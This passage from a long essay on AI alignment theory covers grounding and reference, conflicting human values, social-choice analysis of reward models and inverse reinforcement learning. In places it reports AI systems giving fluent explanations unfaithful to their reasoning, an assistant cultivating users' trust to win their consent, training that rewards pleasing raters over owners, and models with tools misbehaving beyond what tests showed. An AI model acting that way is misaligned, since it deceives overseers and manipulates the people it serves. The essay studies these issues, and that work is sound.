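Bender and Koller also doubted that a system could learn, by reading code, what programs do. Critics replied that programmers write tests into their code. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" is a clue to what the symbols do, because programmers usually write assertions that are true. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a system could learn from such clues.

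They gave the system more help than any body of text could. It can ask an oracle, a source of answers that are always right, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It may ask as many questions as it likes, so long as it eventually stops. From the answers, a program μ computes a representation of each expression. A second program, δ, has no access to the oracle and has to compare expressions from their representations. The system emulates the language if, for all expressions e and e′ that are valid in a context c,

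e and e′ have the same value in c exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′), c) = yes.

Emulation is possible if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Simple sums meet this condition. To represent "2+6", the system goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+6", and records the position of the first that does, which is "8". It would also stop at "8" for "4+4", so the two sums get the same representation. This groups expressions correctly without connecting "8" to eight of anything. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is a link to objects in the world, a system with only text lacks it by definition. They asked whether such a system could at least behave as if it understood.

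The method fails when a language has variables, because a variable can take different values in different contexts. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages, each with its own number M, which may be infinite and is never specified in the programs. Every program contains an ordinary number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M. The system must work out when this function has the same value as the word "True".

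Suppose M is infinite, and the system asks about n = 1, n = 10 and n = 1,000 before it settles on its representations. Each time, the oracle answers that the two are equal. It would have given the same answers if M were 1,001, so the system would have settled on the same representations for that language too. But when n is 2,000, the function returns True in the first language and False in the second, so the system must be wrong about one of them. If the system asked more questions, the same mistake would still occur, but at a larger number.

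This limit is structural, but it depends on demanding conditions. The system must be correct in every context, however large the number. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough, because each answer can halve the range in which M might lie. The system also cannot ask anything after it has stored its representations. If δ could consult the oracle, it could settle each case with one question. An agent that can run the program it is reading has a similar advantage.

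The theorem may also have little to do with the difference between text and the world. The system lacks M, and a person with normal senses who could run these programs but didn't know M would be no better off after any finite number of runs. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be, if anything, harder than code. English has words such as "that", which can depend on things outside the text.

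### Words with a history

Several replies to Bender and Koller deny that reference requires contact with the thing referred to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, begin with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. They then imagine a student, Luke, who has just read this sentence, knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and sends it in a text message. Luke is wrong about Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. His word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano, even though the one substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead.

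Luke is connected to Peano by the name itself, which passed from people who knew Peano through other speakers to the article Luke read. On this view, called externalism, reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam supported it with a story about Twin Earth, where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about "water", yet their words would have referred to different liquids.

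Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the text a model trains on is more than bare form, since the words in it already have histories of use. Whether the model's own words inherit those histories depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses them. They leave open whether it does, partly because belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch (2025) assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they produce can still inherit reference from the training data.

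Others dispute the mechanism. Green (2025) calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial" in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, and Koch has since defended it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models join human chains of communication but holds that their outputs can still be meaningful and true or false. Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which locates meaning inside the speaker.

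If the externalists are right, Luke can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it, and so could a model that was, as Mandelkern and Linzen allow, totally incompetent about the subject. An agent's word "hospital" might refer to hospitals even if the agent treated every hospital's letter as advertising. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts the externalist account but objects that a chain of past uses does not explain how inherited reference guides what a model does. Rhee notes that in practice, people judge whether others refer to something by whether they can tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas, explain how things are related, and accept corrections. A model can have these abilities to varying degrees.

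### Meaning as a place in a network

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, but don't show, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have meaning but no object to point to. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" depends little on the stamps anyone has seen. People can imagine stamps that are made of glass or larger than a house and still recognize them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and reference is an optional part of it.

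Text could reveal these relations because human thought produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They grant that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, including its appearance, and couldn't pick one out from a set of objects. But people who don't know that water is H₂O can't identify it by its chemistry, and they still know a good deal about water.

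The usual objection is that a network of words might have the right structure without being connected to the world. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that matched the word representations of different languages well enough to translate between them, without being told which words correspond. But matching Chinese to English helps Harnad's dictionary reader only if one of the two languages is already connected to the world.

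A few connections may be enough to establish many others, however. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 some colour names with the numerical codes that screens use for them. The model could then produce suitable codes for other colours. It had apparently learned much about how colours relate to one another from text, so it needed only a few examples to match other names to codes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) combines this reply with the externalist one, proposing that grounding requires only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way.

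*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Which kind of grounding matters

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of it, in which a representation may be connected to things in the world, to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to what another speaker has understood, or to a store of knowledge. They argue that only the connection to things in the world, which they call referential grounding, bears on Harnad's problem. Harnad's own remedy is inadequate in their view, because it connects words to images inside the system but does not explain how those images connect to the world.

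Theories of how brains represent things offer two conditions for referential grounding. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, even if indirectly. Most people can think about enriched uranium, for example, without ever having been near it. Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information, because evolution or learning selected it for doing so. Some cells in the visual system, for instance, have the function of detecting edges. If they respond where there is no edge, their response is an error, and this possibility of error distinguishes representing something from merely correlating with it.

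Text meets the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on preference training. If a developer rewards accurate answers, training favours internal states that help the model get facts right. More tentatively, they argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation so that a piece changed sides, the predicted moves changed to match.

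The account also implies that training can ground a state in the wrong thing. For example, if the raters never looked in the bin, training on their ratings would favour states that track what satisfies a rater rather than what the owner wanted tracked.

The journal version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), keeps both conditions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only referential grounding matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the sceptical view as a constraint on general intelligence, holding that a system that connects its representations only to one another, by statistical association, does not represent what its symbols mean.

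### Images, tools, actions and correction

Many current systems no longer fit Bender and Koller's first premise, because they also take in images, run programs, search live sources and act. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think senses and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. The robot system SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps the robot could carry out. The robot's successes and failures never altered the language model, so on their account the model's words referred to no more than they had before it was connected to the robot.

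Training on the results of actions makes a difference. In a 2026 blog post that shares the paper's title, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, the robot's bodily states and its movements. Training keeps some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about the intended result. An email agent could meet the two conditions in a similar way. It reads its owner's mailbox, so a new email from the hospital changes its input. If the owner restores a deleted message and the developer trains on the correction, the training favours states that track which messages she needs.

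Bender and Koller's argument applies to systems trained only on text, a design that developers are leaving behind. The limit it identifies is contingent for any system that also learns in other ways. Searle's argument applies to both kinds of system. The man in the room could follow a manual for numbers from a camera as easily as one for Chinese characters, and he would understand no more than before.

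### Whether missing reference would show in behaviour

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same parameters. One got them through ordinary training, and the other started with random parameters that happened to be the same. On their theory, only the first model's states refer to anything, because the second has no such history. But both would give every possible next word the same probability after any prompt, so the risk to the hospital's letter would be the same whichever model the owner put in charge of her inbox.

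Reference of this kind does not affect what a model does, so its absence cannot by itself create a gap between what a person meant and what the model does. It does affect how people should describe the output. "The hospital has not written" can be a false statement only if its words refer; otherwise it is a string of marks that a reader takes for a statement.

A lack of information about the world does show in behaviour. Suppose the owner types "answer that letter" while looking at a message on her screen. The agent could not work out which message she means from any amount of training text, but it could if it had access to the screen. A human assistant on the telephone would have the same difficulty and ask. *What General Intelligence Requires* observes that legal systems have rules of evidence and standards for expert testimony because reference fails between people too.

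A model's states might also refer to something other than what people have in mind. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that are useful for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as humans do. For example, an agent might have a state that responds to official-sounding letters, while its owner thinks of letters that matter to her. The two categories would match for most of her mail, but a two-line note from her doctor would matter to her without sounding official. The agent would then have a gap in understanding even though its words referred to things in the world.

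## The argument that human values give no single stable target

In the arguments about rules and reference, the problem is that the learner has too few examples or too little contact with the world. The problem could also lie in the values the learner is supposed to match. If people's values conflict, change over time and can't be compared on a common scale, there may be no single target for even a perfect learner to match.

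In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) bases such an argument on three philosophical problems. The argument applies to any method that fixes a formal statement of human values and then trains a system towards it, whether that is a reward function, a list of principles or a learned model of preferences. Spizzirri accepts that these methods make systems more helpful and honest, but denies that they are enough for robust alignment. A robustly aligned system would keep its commitments as it gained new abilities, met situations unlike its training and acquired powerful tools.

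### What people choose and what they ought to choose

In 1739 David Hume observed that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Preference training starts from facts, such as which answer a rater clicked. The record looks the same whether the rater clicked out of moral conviction, on a whim, to fit in, after misreading the question, or to influence the model. Spizzirri argues that more records would not help, because they would still show only what people chose.

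A developer could instead assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details. In an assistance game, for example, the developer assumes that a person has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the machine uses data to estimate that function. Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a moral commitment that does not come from data.

That is right, but how much it matters depends on the target. What the woman meant by "clear out my inbox" is a fact about her, so an agent that tries to match her intention doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is". Hume's gap matters most when the target is what the agent morally ought to do. (The rater's possible motives also raise a separate problem, which is that the same behaviour fits many different preferences. That would be true even if Hume were wrong.)

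### Values without a common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, and that there are no right weights for them to discover. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin was right, no utility function can represent human values completely.

Engineers can reply with a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose a moderation system scores its options for a borderline post on free expression and on safety:

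| Option | Free expression | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 9 | 2 |
| Add a warning | 7 | 6 |
| Remove the post | 1 | 8 |
| Remove it and ban the author | 0 | 7 |

The ban is worse than simple removal in both respects, so the system can rule it out without weighting one respect against the other. The other three options form a Pareto frontier, where any gain in one respect means a loss in the other.

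Spizzirri considers this a real improvement but points out that the system still has to choose one action. It adds a warning if it weights the two values equally, and removes the post if safety counts more than three times as much as expression. The system could also choose at random or ask a person every time, though asking would be impractical for millions of posts.

This objection is weaker than it seems. If there are no right weights, none of the three remaining options is wrong, so a system that adds a warning has not made a mistake. Banning the author would still be a mistake. A partial ordering therefore still gives a standard for identifying mistakes, though it leaves some choices open. People are in the same position, and Spizzirri says they manage only to resolve such conflicts case by case.

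### Concepts that split after deployment

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, the problem of how a reasoning system can work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Daniel Dennett broadened it to the question of how a system decides which features of the world are relevant. Spizzirri's "extended" frame problem is that any fixed statement of values will fail to fit situations that the AI system itself brings about.

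Suppose a developer trains a system to be transparent, which at the time means explaining its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to write clear and convincing explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers. "Transparency" now has two meanings, a clear explanation and a faithful one. Spizzirri argues that the original specification cannot distinguish them, because the distinction did not exist when the developer wrote it. New ratings would not help, because raters would still use the old concept.

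But people have always known that a fluent explanation can be false, since they give such explanations of their own conduct. People who asked for transparency presumably wanted to know how the system reached its answers, and would say so if asked. On this reading, the target never changed. The developer used clarity as a proxy for it, and the system gave clear explanations that didn't show how it reached its answers. That gap may be hard to close, but it is contingent, because it depends on whether anyone can check an explanation against what happens inside the model.

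Another of Spizzirri's cases is more convincing. When millions of people began to write with AI, whether a text had a human author became a pressing ethical question. People who wrote down principles of honesty before then may have had no view about how much help an author should disclose. If so, their principles didn't misstate their view on disclosure, because they didn't have one.

### How the workarounds undermine one another

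Researchers have proposed a workaround for each problem. Rich data about behaviour might bridge the gap between facts and values well enough in practice, several separate objectives might respect plural values, and continued learning might keep up with a changing world. Spizzirri's main argument is that each workaround relies on something that another problem rules out.

Behavioural data can represent people's values only if it reflects them reliably, but people with conflicting values produce conflicting data. If a system has several objectives, someone must choose them and set their priorities, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" means that choice cannot be derived from data. The meaning of the objectives also changes as the system changes the world. New data would keep the system up to date only if people expressed it in new concepts, but they keep using the old ones.

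Spizzirri claims to have proved only that the known workarounds fail in ways that reinforce each other, not that every possible workaround fails. But Spizzirri shows that each workaround is incomplete without showing how large the remaining error is. If the meaning of "harassment" shifts slightly each year and a developer revises the rules annually, the system is behind by at most one year's shift.

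Spizzirri predicts that the error will grow with capability, because a more capable system is better at detecting and exploiting differences between training and use. Spizzirri cites as evidence experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which models with tools misbehaved far more than ordinary tests had suggested. Those results fit the prediction, but they would fit equally well if the values were stable and the models had failed to learn them.

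### When a specification stops being updated

The trap applies only to a specification that has stopped responding to the process it governs, a condition Spizzirri calls closure. A developer can hold fixed a system's parameters, its objective, its human oversight or the concepts through which it interprets values. The system counts as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. Spizzirri considers closure often acceptable for a tool with a narrow task and outside monitoring, but dangerous for an autonomous system.

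One reply is to keep revising the specification. Spizzirri calls this the right direction but argues that retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one, which the system pursues as given until the next revision. An open system would instead revise its own concepts through continuous interaction with people and with the consequences of its actions.

This seems too strict if we consider the developer and the model together. Developers hear complaints, rewrite their published principles and add new concepts. The model's target is fixed between revisions, but most people's values also stay the same from one week to the next, and we don't usually consider them dangerous for it. A machine could act so fast that even a week's delay matters, which was Wiener's worry.

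Openness is risky because a system that revises its values might drift or fall under someone's influence. People would need a standard for monitoring the revisions, and that standard could become closed too. Spizzirri doesn't solve this problem, and grants that the strongest objection to the paper is that "open specification" may be a placeholder for a solution.

### Values that change because of the system

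Großmann also argues that human values do not define a single, fixed target, and divides the difficulty into three problems. The normative problem is deciding what the target should be. The epistemic problem is finding out what people want and what an action will lead to. The dynamic problem is that the target changes, as views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have within a few decades.

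Großmann illustrates the epistemic problem with an AI system that helps a pharmaceutical company improve how a protein binds. The work looks harmless, but the same help could be dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction. Nobody's values change in this example, but people lack a fact that a human chemist would also have lacked.

The dynamic problem is worse when the system itself causes the change in values. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". Suppose the owner of the inbox likes warm letters, but her agent writes curt ones because they are quicker to finish. Her correspondents reply in the same style, and after a year she finds warm letters gushing and gives the agent top marks. An agent that had kept writing the warm letters she originally liked might also have earned top marks after a year. Her final rating could be the same whether the agent met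 her original standard or changed it, so training on that rating would reward both behaviours.

Spizzirri describes a more serious case. An assistant asks users for consent before every important step, and they give it because they have come to trust the assistant. The assistant has cultivated that trust because trusting users are easier to help.

Großmann's paper also suggests a partial answer, arguing that a bad outcome does not by itself show misalignment. If an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000, it might have done exactly what everyone then intended, even if transformers later caused great harm. The target has to be fixed in advance. By that rule, the curt agent failed, because its owner liked warm letters when it started. Changing values still give a target at each moment, but someone must decide which moment counts, and a system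 that always kept to the values people held when it started would resist every later improvement in them.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Even at a single moment, a system that serves several people has to combine what they want. Suppose three colleagues share an email agent and have to decide how it should handle messages from strangers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
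| Ana | answer | file | delete |
| Ben | file | delete | answer |
| Chloe | delete | answer | file |

Ana and Chloe prefer answering to filing, Ana and Ben prefer filing to deleting, and Ben and Chloe prefer deleting to answering. Each colleague's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No reward function can reproduce that cycle, because it would need r(answer) > r(file) > r(delete) > r(answer).

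In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one group ranking of at least three options, and set these conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking compares every pair of options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
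- How the group ranks A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B, and not on what anyone thinks of C.

Arrow's theorem states that only a dictatorship meets all of them. One person's preferences then always become the group's, whatever the others want.

The theorem still allows groups to make decisions. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual response is to drop the last condition and let opinions about C affect how the group ranks A and B. Many reasonable voting rules are then available, but they can produce different results. In their example, 23 people rank three options: four choose ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

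Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs discards the narrowest one (A over B), which leaves B as the winner. Each option wins under one well-known rule, and the votes don't determine which rule to use.

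### What preference training does when raters disagree

Developers who train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers are using a voting rule, even if they didn't choose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard method ranks answers by Borda count if data is unlimited, comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

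Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. The reward model turns the difference between two answers' rewards, r(y) and r(z), into a predicted chance that raters prefer y. Calculus shows that training reaches its optimum when, for every answer y,

average predicted chance that y wins = average share of raters who prefer y,

where both averages run over the answers that y might face. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, up to a change of scale. The left-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda score must also have the higher reward.

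With the 23 voters, C wins 54% of its comparisons on average, B 52% and A 43%. C therefore gets the highest reward, although 13 of the 23 people prefer B to C. With the three colleagues, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, so all the rewards are equal. Changing the model in the last step of training then can't increase the reward, and the KL penalty keeps the old policy as it was. What happens to the strangers' letters would depend on the tendencies the model learned in earlier training.

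Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how this can hurt a minority. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Most users are well off and say no. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of usefulness from reading about the grant and 20% gain twenty points. The average gain is 3.2 points, but four out of five comparisons go against the grant, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Casper and colleagues' raters made a similar error because they overlooked the merits of an answer, but here the error arises only because users need different things.

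Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and someone adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B now wins an average of 70% (40% against A and 100% against the paraphrase) and overtakes A. Language models produce paraphrases all the time, so the reward can depend on how many happen to be in the sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to crowded groups of answers, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

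Raters may also have a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two people think a response deserves 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to that person's real score. The median would stay at 6, so a developer who used medians would remove this incentive.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested one remedy on real data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. A standard model trained on both kinds of rating did so 25.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, without data on which standard each rater had used, and ranked answers by the low end of the range. The rate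 fell to 13.4%, while accuracy in picking the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. A good part of the problem therefore came from reducing two standards to a single score, which the second method avoided.

One answer to cycles is to replace the single winner with a "maximal lottery", which picks options at random, with probabilities chosen so that no alternative would beat it on average. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that *Nash learning from human feedback*, a method that trains a model directly on pairwise preferences, aims at the same solution. The lottery for the three colleagues gives each option a one-third chance. For the 23 voters, it picks B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C, the Borda winner, with only 1/11. Random variation may suit a chatbot that answers a controversial question for many people,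 but few people would want it for a letter from a hospital.

### When everyone agrees and training still gets it wrong

Disagreement can also cause errors on questions where nobody disagrees. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied reward models that score each answer by a weighted sum of its numerical features, with the same weights for every answer. The shared weights limit which combinations of scores a model can give. A reward model needs some restriction like this to score answers that nobody has rated.

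Ge and colleagues proved that a broad family of training methods, including the standard one, can violate two requirements, even when every voter supplies a complete ranking. The first is that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should receive a higher reward. The second is that if the majority preferences form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the reward should produce that ranking.

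The counterexample has six answers. Voters disagree about answers whose features differ a lot, but they all agree on which of two answers with almost the same features is better. Fitting the large, disputed differences improves the training objective more than fitting the small one, and the weights that do this happen to rank those two answers in the opposite order from every voter.

Here the target is clear, but the reward model fails to meet it. The failure is contingent, because Ge and colleagues also constructed a rule that meets both requirements. It ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as the weights allow, and never overrides a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical, and the proof doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice. Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability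 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a training method that violates the two requirements less often than the standard one, on both synthetic and real preferences.

### Fair procedures and separate models

If people can't agree on values, they might still agree on how to decide. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than the true ones. *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, 2025) argues that AI should be aligned with what fair processes produce. Gabriel and Keeling think an AI system's conduct needs a justification that the people it affects can accept, and that aiming at intentions or at "helpful, honest and harmless" does not provide one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similar approach to balancing the claims of users, developers and society.

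Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct system of values but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Spizzirri similarly objects to relying on preferences about how to settle conflicts, since people disagree about those too. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually assume, and favour combining public participation with expert judgement and institutional safeguards.

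These objections show that no procedure is beyond dispute, but a procedure can work even if people dispute it. People who lose an election usually accept the result even if they would have preferred another voting system. Once a group has accepted a procedure and used it to arrive at a principle, an AI system has a definite target, at least until the group revises the principle.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that the plurality of human values is much of an obstacle. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, prints Russell's reply to an essay on the subject. Russell wants machines to learn a separate model of each person's preferences, and to remain uncertain about it, rather than be given one set of values. An action that affects only one group can then follow that group's preferences. If an action affects two groups that want different things, there will be trade-offs "whether the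 choice is made by an AI system, the UN", a company or God.

Russell's example is a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. This requires knowing how strongly people want things, which comparisons alone do not reveal in general. Adding is also only one way to combine utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The sums are equal, but for two people the product is 4 in the first case and 3 in the second, so multiplying ranks the more even result higher. Modelling each person separately therefore does not settle how to treat people who disagree, although it does keep a majority's tastes out of decisions that concern only one person.

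Conitzer and colleagues consider going further and building separate AI systems for groups that disagree. A national government that needs one system for all its citizens does not have that option, and systems with different goals might conflict.

### What the output diverges from

As with Kripke's sceptic, if there is no target, a machine can't miss it, so the conflict between human values can't show that machines are always misaligned. A weaker version of the argument survives, in which people's values settle some questions and leave others open. On the open questions, there is no determinate answer for a system to get wrong. Most moral dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, but, as Russell remarks, the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma. A system that threatened it would go against almost everyone's values, however much people disagreed about other questions.

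Disagreement between people creates a different kind of gap. If Ana wants a letter answered and Chloe wants it deleted, the agent has to disappoint one of them, even if it understands both perfectly. More data or a larger model would not change that, so the limit is structural. But a human assistant would face the same limit, because the two people want incompatible things. Calling this a failure of machines to do what people mean would be misleading.

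The same conflict can arise within one person. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the "voters" in these theorems can be principles instead of people. Ana, Ben and Chloe could stand for one woman's concerns for courtesy, good records and privacy. If she chose whichever option two of her three concerns favoured, her preferences would also form a cycle.

But she can still mean something definite by an instruction. She can tell the agent to file letters from strangers without having worked out how courtesy compares with privacy. If she hasn't thought about strangers at all, the agent can ask. She may make up her mind only as she answers, and the wording of the question may influence her. Conitzer and colleagues wonder whether the "true" values behind such influences are real, but the agent can follow her answer without knowing that. Once she has said "file them", deleting the next stranger's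 letter would go against what she meant.

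## Proofs about inferring values from behaviour

Nobody can give an instruction for every case, so a machine will often have to infer what a person wants by observing her behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formalises this task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high reward.

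The method works well enough to be useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%. Any proof that the method can't work must therefore apply to tasks more demanding than choosing routes.

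### Ambiguities that do little harm

Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, if every outcome has a reward of zero, any behaviour is optimal. They suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also favoured reward functions that are zero in all but a few situations.

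Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the order of a person's preferences as it was. A less obvious change uses any function h that gives a number to each situation s. If γ is the factor by which the person discounts the next step, the new reward for an action a is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average h of the next situation) − h(s).

This works like a loan. A traveller gets an advance for reaching a promising street and pays it back on leaving, so the best route home stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data on an expert's behaviour will remove this ambiguity.

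Ambiguity about the reward function can do harm if the environment changes. Two reward functions that predicted the same behaviour may then predict different behaviour, because the differences between their rewards no longer cancel out. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that observing behaviour driven by the same preferences in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward function up to a constant. This limit is therefore contingent, since more varied data can remove it.

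However, their proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns wants into actions. She may make random mistakes, but she must tend to choose what is better for her.

### A person as a planner and a reward function

Suppose a woman at a lunch counter takes cake instead of salad. She may have wanted cake, or she may have wanted salad and given in to temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer about someone's preferences from their behaviour without knowing how rational they are.

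They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of her good sense, biases and weaknesses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π when p(R) = π. The observer in their theorem knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. For instance, the woman may hate cake but have a planner that makes her eat it whatever she wants. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

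The regret of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy for the person's reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which holds for whatever policy π the machine follows:

largest regret of π under any reward function ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any reward function.

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and a machine has to choose the woman's lunch. The maximum regret is 2, when one dish is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1, and she gets the wrong one. A machine that always serves cake risks that maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, which is half the maximum, and no other rule has a lower worst case. The bound means that nothing in the woman's behaviour rules out a machine doing this badly, though it doesn't predict that one will.

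Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy. At the lunch counter they look like this:

| Account of the woman | Planner | Reward function | Lunch she should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | produces her behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | anything |
| Perfectly rational | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | cake |
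| Perfectly irrational | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | salad |

Most people would prefer a fourth account, in which she likes cake, cares more about her health, and is weak when the cake is in front of her. But all four accounts predict the same actions in every situation she could face.

### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple rules favoured the right answer with plus and quus, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails when we infer values from behaviour. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

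Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, and this takes only one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few more lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R together fit her behaviour, then so does the reward function −R with a planner that reverses the sign of any reward function before using it. The two sign reversals make the program only slightly longer, so a machine that relied on simplicity would find it about as likely that she values her health and sometimes gives in to temptation as that she wants to be ill and usually fails.

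The last step in the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account would have to give the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would need to include that difference. It would also need judgements that aren't in the behaviour, because American and Indian observers have explained the same actions in systematically different ways.

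This part of the work is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account, which would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which changing one pair into another adds only a few bits. What counts as a few is a matter of intuition, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But a language with the sensible account built in would already contain assumptions about people, so this objection doesn't show that simplicity alone can identify that account.

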